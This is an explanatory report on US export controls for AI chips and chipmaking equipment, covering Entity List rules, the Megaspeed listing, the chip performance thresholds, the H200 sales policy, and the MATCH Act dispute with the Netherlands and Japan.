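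A year later BIS listed 13 more Chinese entities involved in AI and advanced chips. They included units of Biren and Moore Threads, which design AI chips and had relied on foreign factories to make them. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* notes that the restrictions apply to contract chipmakers "wherever located". This is about the most serious effect a listing can have on a company that designs chips but has no factory. Among the other footnotes, footnote 3 covers Russian and Belarusian military users, and footnote 5, introduced by BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), extends controls on foreign-made chipmaking equipment to selected Chinese factories.

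### Subsidiaries and the affiliates rule

Until September 2025, a listing applied to the named organisation but not to its legally separate subsidiaries. A listed Chinese company could set up a wholly owned subsidiary under a new name, and exporters could supply the subsidiary as long as they had no reason to think the goods would go to the parent.

BIS ended this with its affiliates rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025. The rule automatically applied the Entity List's restrictions to any foreign company owned 50 per cent or more by listed parties. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains how to calculate ownership. Stakes are added together, so if one listed company owns 30 per cent of a firm and another owns 20 per cent, the firm is covered. Ownership also carries down a chain. If a listed company owns half of firm B, and B owns half of firm C, then C is covered too, even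 though the listed company's indirect share of C is only a quarter.

The rule depends on ownership, not control, so a listed company with 49 per cent of the shares and most of the board seats would not trigger it, although BIS treats such ties as a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before shipping. Companies in the United States are exempt. According to Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Publishes Interim Final Rule Implementing 'Affiliate' Rule* (2025), the rule does not apply to owners on the Unverified List or under denial orders, and a firm with several listed owners faces the strictest of their restrictions.

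Koren and Spicher cite an estimate that the rule extended the restrictions to about 20,000 more companies in China alone. The government's screening list doesn't name them, so exporters have to research their customers' shareholders, and an exporter that makes an honest mistake can still face a civil penalty.

BIS suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end a year later, but on 9 November 2026 BIS extended it through 10 January 2027, as Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports. BIS hasn't repealed or changed the rule, which will take effect again automatically when the suspension ends unless BIS acts again. Until then, as before the rule, a parent's listing doesn't cover a separate subsidiary.

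Lawyers disagree about how much of the rule exporters should follow now. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) advises that the duty to look into warning signs about ownership still applies. That advice seems to conflict with the firm's summary, according to which the suspension also covers the part of the regulations where BIS had put that warning sign. Either way, an exporter who suspects that a subsidiary is buying for a listed parent has to investigate under the older rules.

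### Megaspeed

Because of the suspension, BIS had to name companies one at a time when it acted against Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that began as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming business. On 23 November 2026 BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, the first additions in over a year. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) lists all seven, including Megaspeed's Thai company and its Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix.

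BIS's stated reason was a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. It did not find that any diversion had occurred, and the legal standard did not require it to. The rule identifies no chips that reached an unauthorised user.

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement that Commerce opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected the company together with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, but the departments announced no charges in the statement.

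Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. One of the other six companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singaporean subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Apex lent money to Speedmatrix in 2024 and took the whole business as collateral, according to a Financial Times report cited in *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Alibaba called the listing "erroneous", said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and promised to use all legal avenues. Lending money to a suspected company is weaker evidence of risk than handling its chips, but BIS may well have more evidence that it hasn't published.

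It is unclear why the listing took so long. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed the Commerce Department. "Many other departments were pushing for this, and Commerce had the pen," he said, as quoted by Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. This is odd because the other departments could formally have outvoted Commerce. Perhaps they never forced a vote, or perhaps chairing the committee and issuing the rules gives Commerce more power than its single vote suggests. President Trump attributed the delay to his commerce secretary being careful not to upset China.

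### Does the listing stop chips made in Taiwan?

The Megaspeed entries have no footnote 4. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the National Security Council under President Biden, wrote that the listing therefore "has ZERO effect!", as reported in Raw Story's *'Zero effect!' Expert spots critical flaw in Trump admin's toothless chips crackdown* (2026). He argued that Nvidia's chips are all made in Taiwan, so the listing doesn't cover them without a product rule. He wrote that BIS had applied the footnote to every other Chinese company it listed over access to AI chips, and that it was left out here either by mistake or on purpose.

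BIS rejected this reading. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that exporting advanced AI chips to Megaspeed was now unlawful "even if the chips are produced outside the United States". A Commerce official added that existing regulations gave BIS authority over such chips.

McGuire would be right about the phone processor in the earlier example. But advanced AI chips fall under a separate product rule, section 734.9(h) of the EAR, which doesn't depend on a footnote. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points out that this rule applies worldwide, and that BIS kept it that way in its amendments of 19 November 2026. A top Nvidia chip made in Taiwan is therefore subject to the EAR wherever it goes. Megaspeed's entry requires a licence for all items subject to the EAR, so it covers the chip. BIS has the stronger argument, though no court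 has ruled on it.

McGuire has better grounds for saying that the listing is weaker than earlier ones. With footnote 4, the listing would also have covered less powerful chips, networking equipment and other data-centre hardware made abroad with American tools. Megaspeed may still be able to buy some of these without a licence.

It is unclear how much the listing adds for advanced chips, because Megaspeed already faced other controls. The country licence requirement of 19 November covered its sites in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and Megaspeed couldn't use the exclusion for US-headquartered companies. US investigators have also been examining who owns it. If its ultimate parent is in China, the headquarters rule has applied to it as well, since November 2023 according to National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*. The listing's main effect on AI chips is that officials will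 now presume denial of applications for Megaspeed, rather than review them case by case as they do under the new country rule. Nvidia had stopped selling to the company 17 months before the listing, so the listing matters more for resellers and server makers that had not.

None of this takes away the chips Megaspeed already has. The day after BIS filed the rule, Malaysia's trade ministry said it would advise the country's data centres not to provide space or services to the seven companies. If the data centres follow that advice, it could hurt Megaspeed's existing business more than the American licence requirement.

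## The 2022 and 2023 rules on AI chips

The Entity List covers only named buyers, so a company that BIS has not yet named can keep buying. In October 2022 BIS began requiring a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to anyone in China, and it defined "most powerful" with numerical thresholds. Nvidia then designed new chips to fall just below those thresholds, and BIS has been revising its controls ever since.

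### The purpose of the controls

The Biden administration gave its reasons three weeks before it released the rule. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said that the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. A sliding scale allows older chips to be exported as American technology improves, whereas Sullivan's policy keeps the limit fixed, so the gap grows.

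Sullivan was also encouraged by the controls on Russia earlier that year, which he said had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He concluded that export controls could weaken an adversary's forces over time, as well as prevent particular sales.

In its rule of 7 October, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, to design and test nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and to monitor its citizens. It added that "military-civil fusion", China's policy of joining civilian research and industry to its armed forces, made it harder to tell which items were for restricted uses. The best argument for controlling a whole country is that a blacklist of military buyers won't achieve much if exporters can't tell them from civilian ones. But it means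 that a sale to a Chinese hospital also needs a licence, which BIS will normally refuse.

AI developers need data and algorithms as well as chips, and Sullivan mentioned all three. Officials control chips mostly for practical reasons. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm at almost no cost, and researchers publish many of their methods, which puts those methods outside the EAR. A chip can be in only one data centre at a time, and training a leading model takes thousands of them. American companies design most of the best chips and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of those, so officials have only a few companies to watch.

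Chip controls also have limits. Better algorithms let a developer do more with the chips it already has, and a company that can't buy chips may be able to rent them abroad.

### The 2022 test

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip fell under 3A090 and needed a licence for China if it met both of these conditions:

- It could exchange data with other chips, not counting memory, at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, adding both directions together.
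- It had a processing score of 4,800 or more.

The score is the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. AI chips can usually do twice as many operations at 8 bits as at 16, so the score is about the same either way. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security, a chip scores 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16.

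Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits:

**312 × 16 = 4,992**

Its links to other chips run at exactly 600 GB/s, so the chip met both conditions. Nvidia also advertises 624 trillion operations per second at 16 bits for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, but the rule counts only "dense" ones. BIS relies on the highest figure in the manufacturer's manual or brochure, so an exporter can classify a chip without testing it.

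BIS included link speed because developers split the training of a large model across thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results. Chips with slow links spend more time waiting for those results. The condition also spared gaming cards, which have a lot of processing power but no fast links.

Nvidia responded within weeks by offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 GB/s. The A800's processing score was still 4,992, but its links were too slow to meet the first condition, so it needed no licence. In 2023 Nvidia did the same with the A100's successor, the H100, to make the H800. The H800 had links of 400 GB/s instead of 900 and a score of about 15,800, more than three times the limit.

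Slower links made training less efficient, but engineers could reduce this loss by arranging the work so that chips exchanged less data or exchanged it while calculating. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. The 2022 rule therefore left Chinese developers with chips good enough to train very capable models.

Chips below the rule's limits could still need a licence under a separate control on supercomputers, if the exporter knew they were going into a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system with at least 100,000 trillion operations per second at 64 bits, or 200,000 trillion at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. On Nvidia's published figures, about 3,000 H800s would reach the 32-bit threshold if they fitted into that space. But a buyer could spread them over a larger space, and a supplier might not know the layout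 of its customer's data centre.

The controls initially covered China but not Macau. BIS extended them to Macau in January 2023 with a rule published in the Federal Register, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

### The 2023 test: total performance and density

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its revision on 17 October 2023, together with a separate rule on chipmaking equipment, according to Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023). The chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), says BIS had learned of chips below the old limits with "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. BIS dropped link speed from the test, so slowing a chip's links no longer exempted it.

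BIS also tidied up the processing score, because companies had told it that there were several ways to calculate the number. For example, a chip may multiply two 16-bit numbers and add up the results at 32 bits. Under the 2022 notes, which used the highest bit length of any input or output, one could argue for a score twice as high as the one BIS apparently intended. The replacement is total processing performance (TPP):

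**TPP = 2 × multiply-and-add operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers multiplied**

The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. In practice, TPP is the advertised number of dense operations multiplied by the bit length. The exporter uses whichever bit length gives the highest result.

The second measure is performance density:

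**Performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres**

The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. Only logic dies made with modern three-dimensional transistors count towards the area, so a designer can't lower the density by adding memory or cheap silicon with older transistors.

BIS added a density limit to prevent what it called a "workaround", in which a Chinese company could buy a larger number of small data-centre chips, each below the TPP limit, and get the same total computing power. A small chip made with the latest manufacturing process does a lot of computation per square millimetre, so a density limit can cover it even when its TPP is low.

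The rule has two tiers:

| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a, the most powerful chips | 4,800 or more | Any |
| | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b, less powerful chips | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

A chip falls into a tier if it meets the conditions in either of that tier's rows. The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. This is far above the 4,800 threshold, so the H100 is in the top tier regardless of its performance density.

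Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. It performs 148 trillion operations at 16 bits on a die of about 814 square millimetres:

**TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368**

**Performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9**

The H20 is below the TPP threshold in the first row and the density threshold in the second. Its TPP is just over 1 per cent below the 2,400 in the third row, and its density is below the 3.2 in the fourth. It therefore needed no licence under the rule.

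Applying both tests to Nvidia's main data-centre chips gives the following results for a sale to China:

| Chip | Link speed (GB/s) | TPP | Density | Caught in 2022? | Caught in 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 900 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 400 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| L4 | 64 | about 1,940 | 6.6 | No | Yes |
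| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | No | No |

The density test was meant for chips like the L4, a small, efficient processor with well under half the A100's TPP but more performance per square millimetre.

The density limits also explain why the H20's die is as large as the H100's but has only about 15 per cent of its processing power. A chip with a TPP just below 2,400 needs a die of about 750 square millimetres to keep its density under 3.2. At 2,400 or above, the density must be under 1.6, which takes at least 1,500 square millimetres. But the machines that print advanced chips can expose only about 858 square millimetres at a time. A designer could combine two dies in one package, but would use twice the silicon for little extra performance. So the H20 is close to the most powerful data-centre chip that Nvidia could sensibly build without needing a licence.

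### Notifications and gaming cards

The rule is less strict for lower-tier chips, which an exporter can sell to China under a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. The exporter tells BIS about the planned sale and waits 25 days while officials from several agencies decide whether to object. If they don't, it can ship the chips. The exporter needs a written purchase order, and the buyer can't be military. Data-centre chips in the top tier are not eligible, and licence applications for them face a presumption of denial.

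BIS excludes chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming cards, if their TPP is below 4,800, and allows the same 25-day notification for more powerful ones. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, with a TPP of about 5,300, exceeded that limit. In December 2023 Nvidia introduced a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

### More countries, and Chinese companies everywhere

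In 2022 the licence requirement covered exports to China. From November 2023 it covered exports to every country in country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in A:5 or A:6. The change added Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, among others, but left out Israel, which is in A:6.

BIS was willing to allow most sales to the added countries. For those not under a US arms embargo, it reviewed licence applications with a presumption of approval, and exporters could ship lower-tier chips without a licence or even a notification. The licence requirement mainly let officials see who was buying large numbers of top-tier chips in places from which the chips might move on to China.

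The second extension, the headquarters rule, applies the licence requirement to the foreign sites of companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, with a presumption of denial for those sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security created the rule citing public reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China.

After these changes, a Chinese company could still rent chips owned by someone else. BIS knew this and asked cloud providers for comments on possible rules, including checks on customers' identities. The new country requirement also didn't cover Malaysia and Singapore, which are in none of the three groups.

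The 2023 rule was due to take effect 30 days after BIS announced it. Companies had complained that the 2022 rule gave them too little time, and BIS had answered that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile. On 23 October, BIS told Nvidia that the new requirements already applied to the company's main data-centre chips, apparently because it worried that even 30 days would allow stockpiling.

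### Memory

Neither test measured memory, and Nvidia took advantage of this when it designed the H20. The chip can read 4,000 GB per second from its memory, compared with about 3,350 for the H100, and has 96 GB of memory to the H100's 80.

Memory speed matters most when a model is answering users. A language model writes its answer one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one), and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. It does fairly little arithmetic with each weight, so the processor often waits for data. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights at 8 bits each, or 70 GB in total. If one user is waiting for an answer, the memory sets these upper limits:

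**H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 = about 57 tokens per second**

**H100: 3,350 ÷ 70 = about 48 tokens per second**

So a chip with less than a sixth of the H100's processing power can write this answer about a fifth faster. The advantage shrinks when a provider serves many users at once, because the chip can then use the weights for all of them each time it reads them, and arithmetic becomes the limit again. Arithmetic is also the main limit when the model reads a long document and in most stages of training. But newer "reasoning" models write thousands of tokens before they answer, and developers now train them partly by having them generate large amounts of text. Both changes have made memory more important since BIS wrote the 2023 rule.

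In December 2024 BIS imposed export controls on high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked on top of each other and placed next to the processor. Almost all leading AI chips use it. The new entry, 3A090.c, covers stacks that transfer more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre of their area. BIS set this limit low enough to cover every stack then in production. A stack of the generation used in the H100 transfers about 820 GB/s from roughly 120 square millimetres, or nearly 7 GB/s per square millimetre.

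SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory. A product rule brings the Korean companies' stacks under the EAR. The main targets were Chinese AI chip designers such as Huawei, which could get processors made in China but still depended on foreign memory.

However, the entry doesn't cover memory that is already packaged with a processor. Samsung could no longer sell loose stacks to a Chinese chip designer without a licence, but Nvidia could still ship H20s to China with 96 GB of the same kind of memory inside. This protected Nvidia's market from Chinese competitors but did little to limit China's capacity to run models. In April 2025, BIS wrote to Nvidia requiring a licence for the H20. Later bargaining over the chip was part of trade negotiations with China.

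### The January 2026 policy on the H200

The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory. In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee, as JD Supra reports. Since January 2026 officials have reviewed applications for these sales case by case.

The policy applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 is well within both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, so BIS seems to have set the limits so that it would qualify. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, is excluded. Its B200 has a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000 GB/s.

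To get case-by-case review, BIS requires an exporter to certify or show that:

- the sale won't delay any order from an American customer or take up factory capacity needed for American customers' chips;
- total exports of the product to China and Macau won't exceed half of the amount sold for use in the United States since its launch, measured by TPP;
- the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons uses, and no barred party will have remote access to them;
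- the buyer screens its customers and has described its physical security;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test samples from every shipment.

The exporter must also list any customers from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran, who will rent the chips. If the buyer is a cloud provider, the chip licence also restricts models trained on the chips. The provider can't transfer the weights of these models to a user the exporter hasn't disclosed, unless BIS permits it. It also can't give military users remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips.

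Case-by-case review is available only for exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia must bring the chips to America first, which also lets the government collect its 25 per cent. The presumption of denial still applies to an H200 sent to China from a distributor's warehouse in Thailand. It also applies to a Chinese company's sites outside China, so the same company can get a case-by-case decision for a data centre in Beijing but should expect a refusal for one in Dublin, a difference BIS did not explain.

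The conditions on military use are difficult to check. The exporter depends on its Chinese customer for much of the information, and BIS wrote in 2022 that military-civil fusion obscured who was using what. BIS says it will routinely confirm the certifications but does not say how. The cap on volume is easier to enforce, because Nvidia knows how many chips it has sold. The cap is also generous, since China can have 500,000 H200s if American customers have received a million.

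Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in a press release that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The rule describes a second aim, keeping China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. This is much less ambitious than Sullivan's goal of "as large of a lead as possible". Selling China the H200 while American companies buy Blackwell chips looks a lot like the sliding scale Sullivan wanted to abandon.

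### Designing chips to fit the limits

The main criticism of fixed thresholds is that chipmakers can design chips to fall just below them. Nvidia reduced link speed to make the A800 and H800, which remained exportable for about a year. It then reduced processing power to make the H20. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, publicly warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around the limit to enable Chinese AI, she would control it the next day. Chinese companies kept buying H20s until April 2025. Each revision of the rules takes BIS months, and buyers can stockpile chips in the meantime.

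Defenders of thresholds reply that a chip just below the limit is supposed to be legal. If BIS has set the limit well, the redesigned chip is worse at whatever BIS is worried about, and the American company keeps some of its revenue. A published number also lets exporters know which chips need a license. Without one, they would have to ask BIS about every sale or wait for a letter telling them.

This reply fails for the H800, which had slower links but was still excellent for training. It works much better for the H20 if the aim is to limit training, because a developer would need nearly seven H20s to match the processing power of one H100 and would have to pay for the extra electricity and links. But the H20 lost very little of its ability to run models. In both cases, BIS mistakenly left out a feature that mattered, which it could have fixed while still using thresholds.

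The January 2026 policy partly fixes this problem, whether or not BIS intended it to. It caps a product's exports to China at half of its American sales, so Nvidia can't use case-by-case review for a new chip built just under the 21,000 limit unless it also sells that chip in the United States. But the cap matters only for chips that need a licence. A new chip could still fall below the 2023 limits, as the H20 did, and BIS would probably have to stop it the same way, with a letter.

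## Chipmaking equipment and the agreement with the Netherlands and Japan

A country that can't buy advanced AI chips can try to make them, but it needs machines that only a few companies build. The October 2022 rule therefore restricted American chipmaking equipment as well as chips. But some of the most important machines come from the Netherlands and Japan, whose governments had not agreed to restrict them. The US has spent four years trying to get both countries to match its controls, and Congress is now close to imposing US controls on Dutch and Japanese companies if their governments don't.

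### The machines and who makes them

A factory builds chips layer by layer on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Most layers go through the same few steps:

- **Deposition** adds a thin film of material to the wafer.
- **Lithography** prints the circuit pattern. The factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, and a machine projects the pattern onto it.
- **Etching** removes material where the pattern has left it exposed.
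- **Inspection** finds defects and measuring errors before the factory spends more work on a faulty wafer.

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. It also makes most of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and Japan's Nikon makes some of the rest. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, hold water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. A chipmaker without EUV can use them to print a fine pattern in several passes, but this takes longer and spoils more chips.

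The American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research lead in deposition and etching, together with Japan's Tokyo Electron. Another American company, KLA, leads in inspection. If the US government blocks a sale by Lam, the Chinese customer may be able to buy a similar machine from Tokyo Electron, but it has no other supplier for an EUV machine if the Dutch government blocks that sale.

### The 2022 controls on factories

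The October 2022 rule covers factories in China that make any of the following:

- logic chips (processors) at the 16/14-nanometre generation or better, or with three-dimensional transistors;
- DRAM, the working memory of computers, at 18 nanometres or less;
- NAND, the memory that stores files in phones and drives, with 128 or more layers of cells.

Chinese companies had already reached some of these limits. SMIC had been making 14-nanometre chips since 2019, and YMTC, China's main NAND maker, was selling 128-layer memory. BIS was therefore restricting existing production lines as well as future ones.

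An exporter needs a licence for anything subject to the EAR, even an ordinary American pump or drum of solvent, if they know it will be used to develop or make chips at such a factory. Faegre Drinker's *BIS Announces New Export Controls on Advance Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* explains that exporters of certain listed items, such as chipmaking equipment, needed a licence even if they didn't know how advanced the factory's chips were. BIS also created an entry, 3B090, for specific tools that no Chinese factory could receive without a licence.

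BIS restricted people as well as goods. A "US person" (a citizen, a permanent resident, an American company or anyone in the United States) needs a licence to ship or service items for these factories, even if the items are outside the EAR. An American engineer working for a Dutch company in Shanghai could therefore need a US licence to repair a Dutch machine.

BIS based this limit on its power under ECRA to control US persons' support for weapons of mass destruction. In the Federal Register, it justified the limit with the same argument about military-civil fusion that it used for the chip controls. It then applied its "is informed" power to every US person at once by publishing the notice in the rule.

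The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) put the equipment controls into force the day it released them, and the limit on US persons five days later. Chinese factories had almost no time to stock up on American machines.

Officials normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories, but they review applications case by case for factories in China that belong to companies from the United States or close partner countries. BIS gave Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC one-year permissions to keep supplying their Chinese plants, then replaced these permissions with open-ended ones in 2023. The Trump administration withdrew the open-ended permissions at the end of 2025 and went back to one-year ones.

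### The first weeks

According to press reports, Lam and KLA withdrew staff from YMTC within days, and they stopped installing new machines there and servicing existing ones. On 12 October ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China until it had worked out what the rule meant. Lam warned investors that it would lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion of revenue in 2023.

YMTC reportedly laid off about a tenth of its staff early in 2023. But it kept making chips, because installed machines can run for a while without their makers' engineers. The limit on US persons mainly delayed new production lines.

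BIS loosened that limit in October 2023 by exempting individual Americans working for companies headquartered in close partner countries. ASML's American engineers could go back to work in Chinese factories, while Lam, as an American company, still needed a licence.

### Bringing in The Hague and Tokyo

The United States had already persuaded the Dutch to stop one sale. The Dutch government had licensed ASML to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC. The machine contained too little American technology to be subject to the EAR, so BIS couldn't block it. Secretary of State Pompeo raised the sale with Mark Rutte, the Dutch prime minister, and the Dutch saw an American intelligence assessment. They let the licence lapse in 2019. (Reuters reported this in 2020, and *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from the pro-Trump opinion newsletter Amuse on X, retells it.) The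 Dutch have not allowed an EUV machine to go to China since.

After October 2022 Washington wanted much more. Officials from the three countries reached an understanding in Washington on 27 January 2023 but published no text, so outsiders have had to infer its contents from press reports and the rules that followed:

| Date | Government | New controls |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | United States | Equipment and supplies for advanced Chinese factories |
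| 23 July 2023 | Japan | 23 types of chipmaking equipment |
| 1 September 2023 | Netherlands | ASML's NXT:2000i and newer immersion machines, and some deposition tools |
| 17 November 2023 | United States | More equipment, including two older ASML immersion machines if they are for advanced factories |
| 7 September 2024 | Netherlands | Takes over licensing of those two machines |
| 1 April 2025 | Netherlands | Some measuring and inspection equipment |

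Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese rules name China. Both countries mostly control listed machines, whereas the United States controls nearly everything going to an advanced factory. A Japanese company could therefore still sell unlisted equipment to a factory that the American company Lam couldn't supply.

The dates left Chinese companies most of a year to buy equipment, and existing Dutch licences let ASML deliver most of the newly controlled machines until the end of 2023. Chinese customs recorded almost $40 billion of chipmaking equipment imports that year, 14 per cent more than in 2022. In December, lithography imports from the Netherlands were worth about $1.1 billion, more than ten times as much as a year earlier.

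Some of this was ordinary business. ASML said it was filling old orders from China while other customers delayed theirs, and many of the machines were for older kinds of chips. But the rush in December is hard to explain without the deadline. Chinese companies also kept buying the machines that remained legal. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2024. It also cites an estimate that Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

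### The exemption of December 2024

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its control to chipmaking equipment built abroad. Its rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), covers certain foreign tools that are made with American technology or contain chips made with it. Since nearly every modern machine contains such a chip, almost any tool of the listed types could qualify. BIS also added 140 organisations to the Entity List. According to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), BIS attached footnote 5 to 16 organisations, nine of them new to the list.

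However, BIS exempted equipment shipped from 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, because it was willing to rely on their own export controls. The exemption did not cover South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. A covered deposition tool bound for a Chinese factory therefore needed an American licence if it was shipped from South Korea, but only any licence the Japanese government required if it was shipped from Japan.

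The exemption gave governments a reason to adopt controls like America's, because a government on the list decides for itself what its companies may sell. Companies in other countries have to apply to BIS, which can refuse the sale.

BIS had already tried this on a small scale. In 2023 it claimed control over two older ASML machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, when they were bound for advanced Chinese factories, unless the exporting country controlled them itself. The Dutch government did so in September 2024, and ASML told its shareholders that it would now seek export licenses from the Dutch government instead of the American one. The Dutch minister presented the decision as a matter of Dutch security, but it also removed these sales from the American licensing system.

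The exemption offered in December 2024, though, gave the Netherlands and Japan, the two allies that mattered most, little reason to tighten their controls further. Both were on the list of exempt countries from the first day, and they stayed on it even though they still let their companies service machines in advanced Chinese factories.

China responded to the package by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and restricting exports of graphite (Holland & Knight, 2024). It did not aim these measures at the allies.

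### Servicing and the MATCH Act

Lithography machines can run for decades, but they need spare parts, software and regular adjustment. A government that controls servicing therefore keeps some influence over machines it has already allowed to be exported. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls servicing a major gap, because Applied Materials, Lam and KLA can't service advanced Chinese factories while ASML and Tokyo Electron can.

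In April 2026, members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act to close it. As introduced, the bill would have banned sales of DUV immersion machines and a type of etching tool to all of China. It would also have restricted sales and servicing at every factory run by SMIC, Huawei and three other Chinese chipmakers. The House sponsors later dropped the etching tools from the countrywide ban, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

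Allies would get a deadline to adopt equivalent controls. It was 150 days in the original bill and 240 days in the version that Representative Michael Baumgartner offered in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Baumgartner (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, sets out what would happen to a country that missed it:

- BIS would have to extend American controls to that country's equipment, if necessary by removing its exemption.
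- Any controlled American content, or a single chip made with American technology, could be enough to bring a machine under them.
- BIS would write to the heads of the foreign toolmakers, setting out the new rules and the penalties for breaking them.

BIS could lift these controls once the country adopted its own, but would have to restore them if the country later weakened its rules or granted licences too freely. The countrywide ban would not cover factories already in China that are owned by non-Chinese companies.

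In early December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the MATCH Act in the final defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. Negotiators had softened the part on servicing, according to people familiar with the talks cited by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines but would not face an outright ban.

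That may be a small concession. The April bill sought "a licensing policy of denial" for servicing, according to U.S. Congress materials. Baumgartner's June text already required only a licence, but it also made officials certify that they reviewed servicing applications "under the same standard". That seems to mean the presumption of denial that applies to sales. If the final bill keeps that clause, ASML could apply for a licence and usually be refused.

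### The allies' objections and Washington's reply

The Dutch object most strongly to Washington deciding what a Dutch company may do with Dutch machines. "The US is not the boss of Veldhoven," said the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, referring to the town where ASML is based. *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (NL Times, 2026) reports that talks in Washington had already irritated him in June. By November his government was calling the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, supported the Dutch, saying that allies should agree on controls rather than impose them, and that Europe's own controls had no leaks (Mediafax, *O lege americană privind exporturile către China provoacă tensiuni cu UE*).

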